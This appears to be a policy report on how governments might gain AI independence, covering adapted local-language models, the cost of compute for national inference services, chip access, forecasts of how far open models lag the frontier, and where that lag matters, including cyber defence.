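Adapted models compete best at translation. Akera and colleagues scored each model's translations from 0 to 1 by how closely they overlapped with a human translation. Averaged over both directions of translation, Sunflower 32B scored 0.40, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.35 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.29. Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages.

Sunflower did worse than GPT-4o on knowledge, however. On a multiple-choice exam in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower scored 41.7% and GPT-4o scored 64.8%, while guessing would score about 25%. The gap matters because Uganda's Ministry of ICT, in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects Sunflower to improve access to information on health and farming, where a fluent wrong answer could do harm.

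Those competing models date from 2024 and 2025, and few results from 2026 compare adapted and frontier models in the same neglected language. Sunbird AI has since announced that the speech recognition model in its second version outperforms Gemini and GPT-5.1, but this is the developer's own result and covers only transcription. In a more recent comparison by Chen and colleagues, on languages with more data, Thomson scored 78.4 on multilingual tasks, against 82.7 for GPT-5.4, 83.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.7 for the best model tested.

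In Spanish, open models not adapted to the region did better than Latam-GPT on most tests. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which is less than half the size of Latam-GPT, scored 82.9 on the academic exam, compared with Latam-GPT's 45.8, and 67.0 on the smaller regional test, compared with 54.2. Latam-GPT led only on the larger regional test, with 39.5 to Gemma's 31.3.

On this evidence, a ministry could reasonably use an adapted model for translation even when it has access to frontier models. For questions that need broad knowledge or reasoning, the adapted model is a fallback, and officials should measure how many of its answers are acceptable before relying on it.

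### When a better general model arrives

Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* argues that large companies can adapt their own products to Latin America at minimal cost. They probably can, but a local model would still be useful as a fallback, because a state would lose access to even a superior hosted model if the provider cut it off. The local model becomes redundant when a newer open-weight model does the job as well on the same servers.

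Yu and colleagues measured how quickly that can happen. Their training raised Qwen 3 4B's score across 20 African languages by 23.4 points, from 31.5 to 54.9. The next generation, Qwen 3.5 4B, started at 46.0 and reached 57.1, about half the gain. On five other languages, including Luganda and Wolof, Qwen 3.5 4B scored only 32.3 untrained, and training on the original 20 did not raise that score. Adding text in the five languages raised it to 48.6. Local models in Swahili or Spanish will therefore probably become redundant well before those in Wolof.

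Suppose a service handles 300,000 requests a month, and adaptation raises the share of acceptable answers from 40% to 70%. That is 90,000 more acceptable answers a month, so over two years the $2.5 million project costs about $1.16 for each additional one. If, after the first year, a new open model reaches 60% without adaptation, the advantage shrinks to 30,000 answers a month and the average cost over the two years rises to $1.74. A government can limit the loss by testing each major open release on its own questions and retiring the local model once it no longer performs better.

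The data lose value more slowly. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* suggests that CENIA's text and tests may stay useful longer than its weights, since they could improve any later model or supply facts for it to look up. Sunbird AI has already moved to a newer base with *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, a preview that covers 67 African languages. A team that keeps its data in order would avoid spending most of the $2.5 million budget again on the next base.

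### What the country still depends on

The supplier of an open-weight model decides whether to release another base model, and on what terms. Chen and colleagues argue that a team can build each generation on its own previous one, until the original supplier hardly matters. That would preserve independence, but the team would have to produce the general improvements that other adapters get free with each new base. *Local Knowledge at a Price*, an earlier version of the Latam-GPT evaluation, argues that an adapted model is limited by the capabilities of its base. Thomson's gains show that this limit can be raised, but at a cost few governments would accept.

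Most developers keep their training data secret, so a government cannot check whether a base model was trained on pirated books or on the questions in a public test. But Apertus's developers published its training data and code, which was one reason Ticino chose it over the French model it had used before.

Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) warns that a tuned model inherits cultural biases from the original. Tuning can change some of them. On Thomson Reuters' own test of political neutrality, Qwen scored 51.5 and the tuned model, Thomson, scored 97.3. But a team can correct only the biases it thinks to look for, and tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

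Nobody can recall weights that a country has already downloaded. Meta could end a licence and sue, but it could not switch off a copy in a government data centre. Without new base models, the adapted model would fall behind the frontier, and its knowledge of events would go out of date unless the country kept training it. To do that, the country needs its own copies of the base weights, tokenizer, training code, local text, tests and the adapted model's weights.

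## Pricing the compute to run models for a population

A country pays to train or adapt a model once per model generation, but it pays for inference on every request. If 10 million people each send 10 requests a day to a national service and each reply is 1,000 tokens long, the service generates 100 billion tokens a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one. If the service used DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, generating replies for about 15 months would take as much computation as the whole training run. A government that downloads an open-weight model for free would therefore do most of its spending on independence to run the model.

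### From users to chips

The invented service writes an average of 1.16 million tokens a second. If the busiest minutes of the day bring two and a half times the average, a cluster big enough for them will run at 40% load over the whole day. A server with eight chips that can produce 20,000 tokens a second will then average 8,000, so the service needs

1,157,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 145 servers, or 1,160 chips.

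The figure of 20,000 tokens a second per server is an assumption that suits a medium-sized model. The cloud company Spheron reports that Nvidia's H200 chip produced about 3,100 tokens a second in an industry benchmark of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, or about 25,000 for an eight-chip server. Larger models are much slower. Eight H200s produced about 5,600 tokens a second with the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in *Blackwell Dominates*, a test by the cloud company CloudRift.

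A chip's output also depends on how long users will wait. A server writes a reply one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's weights from memory. It can use the same fetch to write the next token for many users. Serving more users at once raises the chip's total output but slows each reply. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. A public chatbot can run near the slower speed, since few people read faster than 25 tokens a second.

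Long questions need more chips too. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* measured 8,973 tokens a second per chip, but each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so each chip produced only about 1,000 tokens of replies a second. If every question to the national service came with documents that long, the service would need about 2,900 chips.

### Paying a provider, renting or buying

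At an assumed $0.50 per million output tokens, a provider would charge the service $18.3 million a year. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a higher price for V4 Flash, the cheaper of the company's two main models: $0.66 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.32 at peak times. If all its traffic were off-peak, the service would pay $24 million a year for output, plus a smaller charge for input. Peak times on weekdays include 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. in Nairobi, but fall at night and in the early morning in São Paulo, so a Kenyan ministry would pay more than a Brazilian one for the same work. DeepSeek also limits customers to 2,500 simultaneous requests. The service would average about 23,000 at 50 tokens a second per user, so it would need a special agreement.

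Those prices are for open-weight models. SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens for AI tools in early 2026, mostly for harder work such as coding. At that rate, the national service would cost $183 million a year.

Renting chips lets the government choose the model and keep its version fixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) reports a median posted price of $4.61 an hour for an H200 in November 2026, with offers from $2.09 to $13.78. Renting 1,160 H200s around the clock for a year would cost $47 million at the median price and $21 million at the lowest, excluding staff. A government that can return chips at night will pay less. Long contracts are also usually cheaper, but their prices can rise quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

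Availability matters more than price for a country that plans to rent GPUs only after a cut-off. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that half the companies it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s, and the national service needs 18 times as many. If a cut-off affected several countries, they would all try to rent at the same time, so a forecaster should assume a country can replace the service within two weeks only if it has a reservation contract.

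The cloud company Akash Network puts the purchase price of an eight-chip H200 server at about $370,000, in the middle of the $320,000 to $420,000 range from the consultancy IntuitionLabs. At that price, the 145 servers would cost $54 million. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* gives the power draw as 1.37 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The other inputs in the table are assumptions.

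| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $54 million, plus 15% for networking, spares and installation (assumed), spread over five years (assumed) | $12.3 million |
| Interest | 10% on half the purchase price (assumed) | $3.1 million |
| Power | 1.6 megawatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour (assumed price) | $2.1 million |
| Data-centre space | $150 a month per kilowatt (assumed) | $2.9 million |
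| Staff | 30 people at $60,000 (assumed) | $1.8 million |
| Total | | $22.2 million |

That comes to $2.18 per chip-hour, or $0.61 per million tokens. The hourly figure is close to the $2.05 that SemiAnalysis models for small buyers of cloud capacity.

### The load at which owning pays

Nearly all of the owner's costs are the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so the break-even load is

annual cost of the cluster ÷ (provider's price × tokens the cluster could write in a year at full load).

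At full load, the 145 servers could generate 91 trillion tokens a year. Buying that many from a provider at $0.50 per million would cost $45.7 million, compared with $22.2 million to own the servers, so owning is cheaper if they run above 48% of capacity. Compared with DeepSeek's off-peak price, owning is cheaper above 37%.

The choice of chip and model can change the answer, as the next table shows. Spheron reports that Nvidia's newer B200 produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as the H200 on gpt-oss-120b. The B200 result came from a system that links 72 chips, so the second row assumes that an eight-chip server keeps the same advantage. That row also uses IntuitionLabs' middle price of $450,000 per server and the 1.71 kilowatts per chip in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*.

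| Model and chip | Chips | Purchase and installation | Cost per year | Cost per million tokens at 40% load | Break-even load against $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on H200s | 1,160 | $62 million | $22 million | $0.61 | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b on B200s | 464 | $30 million | $12 million | $0.32 | 26% |
| GLM-4.6 on H200s | 4,144 | $220 million | $75 million | $2.04 | Above 100% |

The last row makes owning look worse than it should, because a provider would charge more than $0.50 for a stronger model. At the $1.98 DeepSeek charges off-peak for V4 Pro, its larger model, the GLM-4.6 cluster would break even at 41%. CloudRift also tested GLM-4.6 with long questions and long replies, which probably slowed it down.

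B200s look like the best purchase, if a government can get them at that price. Sarı found that only 15% of rental listings for B200s were confirmed as available. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that the increase will reach servers with Grace Blackwell chips, which are in the same family as the B200, in early 2027. A 15% rise would raise the break-even load only from 26% to about 28%. The greater financial risk is that the price of a given quality of answer falls every year, while the owner's costs are fixed for five years.

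The World Bank describes a choice between building data centres and securing affordable access to foreign clouds. A government can also do both, which may be the cheapest option. Suppose demand is 400,000 tokens a second for ten hours at night and averages 1.7 million for the other fourteen, never dropping below a million in those hours. Fifty H200 servers, which can generate a million tokens a second, would run at 75% load and handle 65% of the traffic. They would cost $8.8 million a year, and a provider would charge $6.4 million for the rest. The total of $15.2 million is less than the $18.3 million for buying everything from the provider or the $22.2 million for owning all the servers needed. If the provider withdrew, the government's servers could still handle up to 65% of requests, minus any share for which the local model's answers were unacceptable.

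### Small countries and regional centres

Owning the servers compares much less favorably with paying a provider in a small country. With 100,000 daily users, the same service would need two H200 servers and a third as a spare. Keeping them running day and night might take eight people, and their pay would exceed the cost of the hardware. Owning the servers would cost about $900,000 a year, while a provider would charge $183,000. The extra $720,000 a year is a modest price for insurance if the service is important enough.

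Ten countries of that size could share 17 servers and 12 staff for $3.1 million a year, or $310,000 each. Most of the saving comes from sharing spares and staff. Larger countries would gain from sharing mainly if their busiest hours differed, since the same chips could then serve one country after another.

| Option | 10 million daily users | 100,000 daily users |
|---|---|---|
| Provider at $0.50 per million tokens | $18.3 million | $0.18 million |
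| Renting H200s at the median posted price, before staff | $46.8 million | $0.65 million |
| Buying H200s | $22.2 million | $0.90 million |
| Sharing a regional centre | $18.1 million, if sharing raises the load to 50% | $0.31 million, among ten countries |

The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) recommends shared regional computing, or access through international organisations, for countries with weak grids and little AI industry, such as Cambodia, Myanmar, Sudan and Chad. The financial case for sharing a regional centre is good, but every country except the host would still be using chips on foreign soil. In a crisis, the host could favour its own ministries or lose its connection to the other members. Members would need to agree beforehand who gets capacity when there isn't enough. A forecaster should count only the share a country is guaranteed, and only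 if the country has a network route to the centre that would survive the event being forecast.

### The smallest cluster that can hold a large model

Some models need more than one server to run at all. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each, but a server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of memory. The published file is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, so it would not fit in the 1.44 terabytes of eight B200s either. The guide *Kimi K3*, from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, uses two H200 servers. AMD says the model fits on one server with eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gigabytes each.

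Servers that can hold a model in memory may still be too slow to serve many people. One user reported on Hugging Face that Kimi K3 wrote about 147 tokens a second in total on two H200 servers, with 54 requests running at once. At that speed and 40% load, $740,000 worth of servers would give about 500 people ten 1,000-token replies each per day. The user had not reached the system's limit, and a skilled team would do much better. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommends at least 64 chips for serving the public, according to the cloud company Thunder Compute. Sixty-four H200s would cost about $3 million. A small country could therefore download the strongest open-weight model but have no practical way to offer it to many people, so its fallback should be a model its servers can run quickly.

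### Where the chips are

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped the data-centre regions of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They found 101 regions with AI chips, in 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of these regions, Latin America had six, India had three and Africa had one, in South Africa. No low-income country had any. The chips outside the richest countries were older. Apart from China, India was the only low- or middle-income country where these companies offered Nvidia's A100, then three years old.

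The map is dated, and neither it nor the same group's later census counts the chips in each region. Cloud companies keep those numbers secret, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed people who said some regions have very few chips. So a region on the map may be unable to take on a national service at short notice.

**India** has the largest public programme among the poorer countries. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that start-ups and researchers can use the chips for about ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour. The government invited private cloud companies to supply most of the chips at a fixed price, and it subsidises the users. An answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house, puts the average price in the first bids at ₹115.85 an hour, 42% below the market price. If that is still the average, the government pays about ₹51 for each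 hour of use.

This arrangement gave India quick access to chips, since the bidders had already installed 14,461 of the first 18,693. It also leaves ownership and maintenance to companies under Indian jurisdiction. If all 38,231 chips were as fast as H200s, they could serve about 330 million people at the invented service's rate. But the chips are of mixed types, and the programme has allocated them to projects that train and test models as well as to 78 projects from government bodies. The independent analysis site veda.ng finds no official proof that users are occupying chips on close to that scale. It reports that the programme had received ₹4 billion of an approved ₹104 billion by February 2026.

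African programmes are far smaller. The University of Cape Town's $4.2 million grant for research computing would buy about 11 H200 servers if the university spent it on nothing else, enough to serve 760,000 of the hypothetical users. Private investment may add more. Cassava Technologies, a pan-African telecoms and data-centre company, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. A government could rent chips from such a company without relying on an American cloud, but it would need a contract that reserves capacity, because commercial customers will want the same chips.

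Power cuts add fairly little to the cost. If the grid fails for 10% of the year and diesel power costs 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, fuel would add about $350,000 a year to the H200 cluster's $22.2 million, plus the price of generators and batteries. Getting a large enough grid connection may be harder. The H200 cluster draws 1.6 megawatts, which is above the practical limit of 1 megawatt in the study of Brazil and Mexico, while the B200 cluster draws 0.8 megawatts. Public opposition can also delay a site. The Tony Blair Institute describes protests in Uruguay and the Mexican state of Querétaro over the strain that data centres put on water supplies and on grids already prone to blackouts.

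### What the owner still depends on

An owner who can no longer buy chips loses capacity slowly. If 3% fail each year, a cluster of 1,160 chips will still have about 1,060 after three years. The 3% rate is an assumption, but at twice that rate the cluster would still keep more than four-fifths of its capacity. Growth in demand is a bigger problem. If the number of users doubles over those three years, the same cluster can serve fewer than half of them, even if the supplier takes no further action.

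Software becomes outdated faster than hardware. The H200 has no circuits for arithmetic in the 4-bit format Moonshot used to release Kimi K3, so it has to convert the weights as it runs, which slows it down. The Hugging Face user also found that a memory fault kept one popular program from loading the model properly on H200s, and had to switch to another. Both programs are open-source, so a country can keep its own copies, but the drivers they depend on come from Nvidia. An owner who loses access to driver updates can keep running today's models but may struggle with next year's. Moving to another company's chips means testing and tuning everything again.

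Export rules determine whether an owner can expand, and they can change faster than a government can build a data centre. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe how Nvidia designed the H800 and A800 for China in 2023 to stay within American limits, and the United States soon banned those as well. Most other countries have faced fewer restrictions but have had little certainty. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to cap sales of advanced chips to most of the world. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

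Chinese chips carry supply risks too. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. A country that ignored the warning would risk losing access to American technology and would depend on Huawei and the Chinese government for spare parts and future orders. A forecast for 2029 should therefore count chips already installed, discount those on order by the chance that a licence is refused or delayed, and give little weight to expansion plans that have no supplier yet.

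## Forecasting how far the alternatives will lag

Even if a government owns its chips, any model it trains or downloads will usually be weaker than the best one it could rent. There are two ways to measure this capability lag. The *matching lag* is the age of the frontier model that the country can equal today. The *waiting time* is the time until the country can afford to equal today's frontier. On current trends the waiting time is nearly twice as long, so forecasters should specify which one they are predicting.

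### Deriving the matching lag and the waiting time

Suppose training a frontier model costs C today, and this cost grows by a factor g each year. The cost of training a model of any fixed ability falls by a factor h each year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. The country can spend B.

A frontier model from L years ago cost C ÷ g^L when it was new. Training an equally good one today costs less again, by a factor of h^L. The country can therefore match a frontier model of age L when

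C ÷ (g × h)^L = B, which gives L = ln(C/B) ÷ (ln g + ln h).

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The waiting time W depends only on h, because today's frontier is a fixed target:

C ÷ h^W = B, which gives W = ln(C/B) ÷ ln h.

If a frontier run costs $500 million and the country has $20 million, C/B is 25. With g at 2.4 and h at 2.8, the matching lag is 3.22 ÷ (0.88 + 1.03), or about 1.7 years, so in December 2026 the country could train a model roughly as good as the leaders had in spring 2025. The waiting time is 3.22 ÷ 1.03, or about 3.1 years, so the country would reach the December 2026 frontier in early 2030.

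By then the matching lag would have grown from 1.7 years to 3.1. On a constant budget, the lag grows each year by ln g ÷ (ln g + ln h), which is 0.46 years, or about 5.5 months. To keep it steady, the country would have to raise its budget as fast as frontier costs rise, from $20 million to about $276 million in three years. Doubling the budget once shortens the lag by only 4.4 months.

### Updating the growth rates

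A g of 2.4 is near the bottom of Woodward and Rogoyski's range of 2 to 3.5. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies 2.8. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November), is for compute rather than cost, with frontier training compute growing fivefold a year. If we assume that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, costs grow by a factor of 5 × 0.7, or 3.5, a year.

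Company accounts support the same conclusion, but they are less suitable evidence because their totals for compute spending include the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient, which can be used for h. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which makes h 2.8. A second estimate is about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. All three exclude falling hardware prices. If computing also gets 30% cheaper each year, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain cuts the cost of training by a factor of 2.8 ÷ 0.7, or 4.

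The assumed price of computing doesn't affect the matching lag. Cheaper chips lower g and raise h by the same factor, so g × h stays at 5 × 2.8, or 14. However, cheaper chips do shorten the waiting time.

| Assumptions, with C/B at 25 | g | h | Matching lag | Waiting time | Yearly widening of the matching lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 5.5 months |
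| Slower growth in frontier costs | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 months |
| Fivefold compute growth, computing 30% cheaper each year | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 5.7 months |
| The same, with Amodei's efficiency gain | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.1 years | 1.8 years | 5.0 months |

The third row fits the 2026 evidence best. Its matching lag is shorter because when frontier spending grows faster, last year's frontier model cost less relative to today's, so a given budget is enough to match a more recent one. The shorter lag is only partly good news for the country, because the frontier also improves more in each month of it.

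The lag is less sensitive to the budget ratio than one might expect. Cutting the country's budget from $20 million to $5 million would raise C/B to 100 and the third row's figures to 1.7 and 3.3 years. A forecaster who is unsure whether a frontier run costs $300 million or $1 billion can still make a useful estimate, provided C and B cover the same things. Comparing the cost of a lab's final run with the budget for a country's whole programme would make the lag look too short.

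### Turning an index score into months

Few countries will train their own models from scratch, so the lag of open-weight models matters more to most of them. The best general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. In its standard form,

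expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model gets 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses no information about release dates or training compute, so any steady rise over time comes from the test results themselves.

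Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Before then, it rose by 6 points a year.

There are two ways to convert a model's score into a lag in months. One is to look up when a closed model first reached that score. The other is to divide the gap to the best closed model's score by 14 and multiply by 12. The table applies both to Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, measuring each lag on the day the model came out.

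| Model | Score | First closed model to reach that score | Lag by date | Lag by score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (China), July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (China), June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (China), April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 11.9 months | 11.6 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France, high-income), April 2026 | 142.5 | o1, December 2024 | 16.3 months | 16.5 months |

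Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model of the summer and by far the largest. On Epoch's index it was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model, and 4 behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score has a 90% range of 154.7 to 159.7, so the 4.4-month lag could be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 months. Kimi K3 can look closer to the frontier on other tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and Sol on 19, but Moonshot chose and published those tests.

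Qwen 3.6 35B is the more realistic comparison for a small country because it fits on one server. It lags by about a year, which is consistent with an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less.

According to Epoch AI, the best open models as a group lagged the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points between January and May 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier advances in jumps, so a strong new closed model widens the score gap at once, while the lag in months grows only as time passes. A range of four to seven months is therefore safer than either figure alone.

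The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the method of conversion. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' index and estimated that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, half the lag in the table. Epoch AI found that open models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026 and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly.

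Open models show little sign of catching up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they lagged the frontier by three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes the gap as slightly wider by May.

### Mistakes to avoid when comparing scores

By November 2026 the frontier had reached 174, Epoch's score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November. Kimi K3, at 157.3, was nearly 17 points, or 14 months, behind. This overstates the gap, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, while the November newsletter lists it at 169. Epoch also changed its statistical method on 4 November. If Kimi K3's score would have risen by the same 3 points, the gap is under 14 points, or about 12 months. Measured by date, the lag was eight months, since GPT-5.4 Pro had reached Kimi K3's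 level in March.

Most of that increase since July comes from Kimi K3 getting older. A country that installs a new open model once a year, each 4 months behind when installed, will be 16 months behind just before the next change and about 10 months behind on average. Time spent testing and installing each model adds to the lag.

Converting points to time at 14 points a year also fails for old scores. Latam-GPT came out in June 2026, but its base model, Llama 3.1 70B, scores only 125.5. If adaptation left its general ability unchanged, Latam-GPT was 37 points behind the frontier, or 32 months at that rate. Measured by date, the lag was 39 months, because GPT-4 passed that score in March 2023 and the frontier then rose more slowly for a while. Epoch AI earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024, so it is also uncertain when to switch rates. For scores below about 137, the level at which reasoning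 models began, it is more reliable to look up when the frontier reached the score.

No model from a middle- or lower-income country other than China appears in Epoch's September data. The nearest equivalents are the UAE's Falcon models, and the latest one with a score dates from May 2024. A forecaster can still estimate a minimum lag for Sarvam's larger model, which scored well below OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the outside evaluation. On Epoch's scale, gpt-oss-120b has 140.7 points, a score that closed models first passed in December 2024. If the two models would rank in the same order on Epoch's index, Sarvam's was at least 14 months behind when it appeared in February 2026.

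### Checking the formula against finished models

These lags allow a rough test of the formula. Chip prices cancel out of the matching lag, so the test can use training compute instead of money. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though it labels the figure speculative. The formula for training compute gives about 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Sarvam's larger model, so GPT-5 took about 92 times as many. With g × h at 14, the matching lag should be about 21 months, which is consistent with a lower limit of 14 months.

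The formula does worse for an experienced Chinese lab. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, so GPT-5 took 11 times as many, and the predicted lag is 11 months. The actual lag in January 2026 was 5.7 months. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with a frontier model that used more compute than GPT-5 would make the predicted lag even longer.

One likely reason is that the formula leaves out help that followers get. They can read about methods that the leaders paid to discover, and they can train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest using the formula's full lag for a new national team and perhaps half of it for a team as capable as Moonshot's.

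Adapting a model can also recover some lost time in a chosen field. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training made up for as much as seven months of frontier progress. However, they treat their Qwen base model as comparable to the frontier of November 2025, while its score on Epoch's index matches closed models from June 2025.

### Why answers get cheaper faster than training

The price of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. That figure is much larger than h and has attracted attention since September. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of maths, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well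 for 0.04 cents a question.

It would be a mistake to put 13 into the waiting-time formula, which would cut the wait from 2.3 years to 1.3, because Roodman and Bye measured what a customer pays for answers, while h measures what a developer spends to create the model. Suppose a developer can reach the same score with 40 billion weights trained on 1 trillion tokens or with 10 billion trained on 4 trillion. Both take 2.4 × 10^23 operations to train, but the smaller model costs about a quarter as much to run. Developers have moved strongly toward training smaller models on more data. Epoch AI found in 2025 that recent models were trained on 20 times more data per weight than a well-known 2022 study recommended.

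Competition also lowers prices without making training cheaper. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, and suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for it. After controlling for competition and dividing out falling hardware prices, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds an efficiency gain of about threefold a year, close to the values used for h.

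The 13-fold figure can help a ministry budget for hosted access. If it can pay only a twenty-fifth of what a task costs today, it should be able to afford the task in about 15 months at the average rate, or 25 months at the slower rate. The estimate ranges from seven- to tenfold a year on games tests to 16- to 19-fold on maths tests.

Falling prices do not by themselves make a country more independent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that frontier companies' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability, which he considers one reason open models threaten those companies less than people think. A ministry choosing on price alone could therefore stay with a foreign provider. It might also become more dependent, since CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* argues that buyers spend more on AI in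 total when it gets cheaper.

### Whether the lag matters

CatalystNeuro also argues against worrying much about the frontier, because a great deal of useful work needs a good enough model used many thousands of times rather than the best one. The index formula supports this for easy work but not for hard work. If s is 0.2, an invented value, models with abilities of 157 and 162 would score 99.5% and 99.8% on a test of difficulty 130, but 7% and 17% on a test of difficulty 170.

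**Answering tax questions** is a good test of the sufficiency argument. Chen and colleagues compared models on tax work and coding:

| Score, % | Best closed model tested | Kimi K3 | Qwen 3.6 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 88.7 | 88.3 | 86.2 |
| Tax research reports | 85.8 | 85.1 | 68.0 |
| Coding | 57.4 | 66.8 | 39.8 |

A model that fits on one server came within three points of the best model on plain questions, despite being about a year behind the frontier on Epoch's index. A year's lag matters very little for a taxpayer helpline. But all the models got more than a tenth of the questions wrong, so an authority that required 90% accuracy would have to reject all of them, including the American ones.

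The argument is weaker for the same authority's research reports and software, where the small model fell far behind. Kimi K3 kept up on both but needs far more hardware. The comparison also leaves out stronger closed models such as Claude Fable 5, so the full gap on hard work is probably larger.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, since defenders can use the skills attackers use to find their own weaknesses first. They report a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

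A defender could make up some of that difference by trying more often. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, about the same as a single attempt with the best closed models. Repetition would help much less on a harder test, which asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the V8 software engine. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would probably get less from them.

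For this kind of work, a lag of a few months is a real loss. That does not mean every ministry needs a frontier model for security. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that basic failings, such as unpatched systems, still account for most successful intrusions, and a weaker model can help fix those. Attackers can download open models too. Epoch AI found in October that China's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the update. A government therefore needs to install fixes quickly, whichever model it uses.

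Some work is still beyond every model. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of employees. A country without frontier access would lose little on such tasks today, but once frontier models succeed at them, it would have to wait longer to benefit. That delay could matter a great deal in research, where being first has value.

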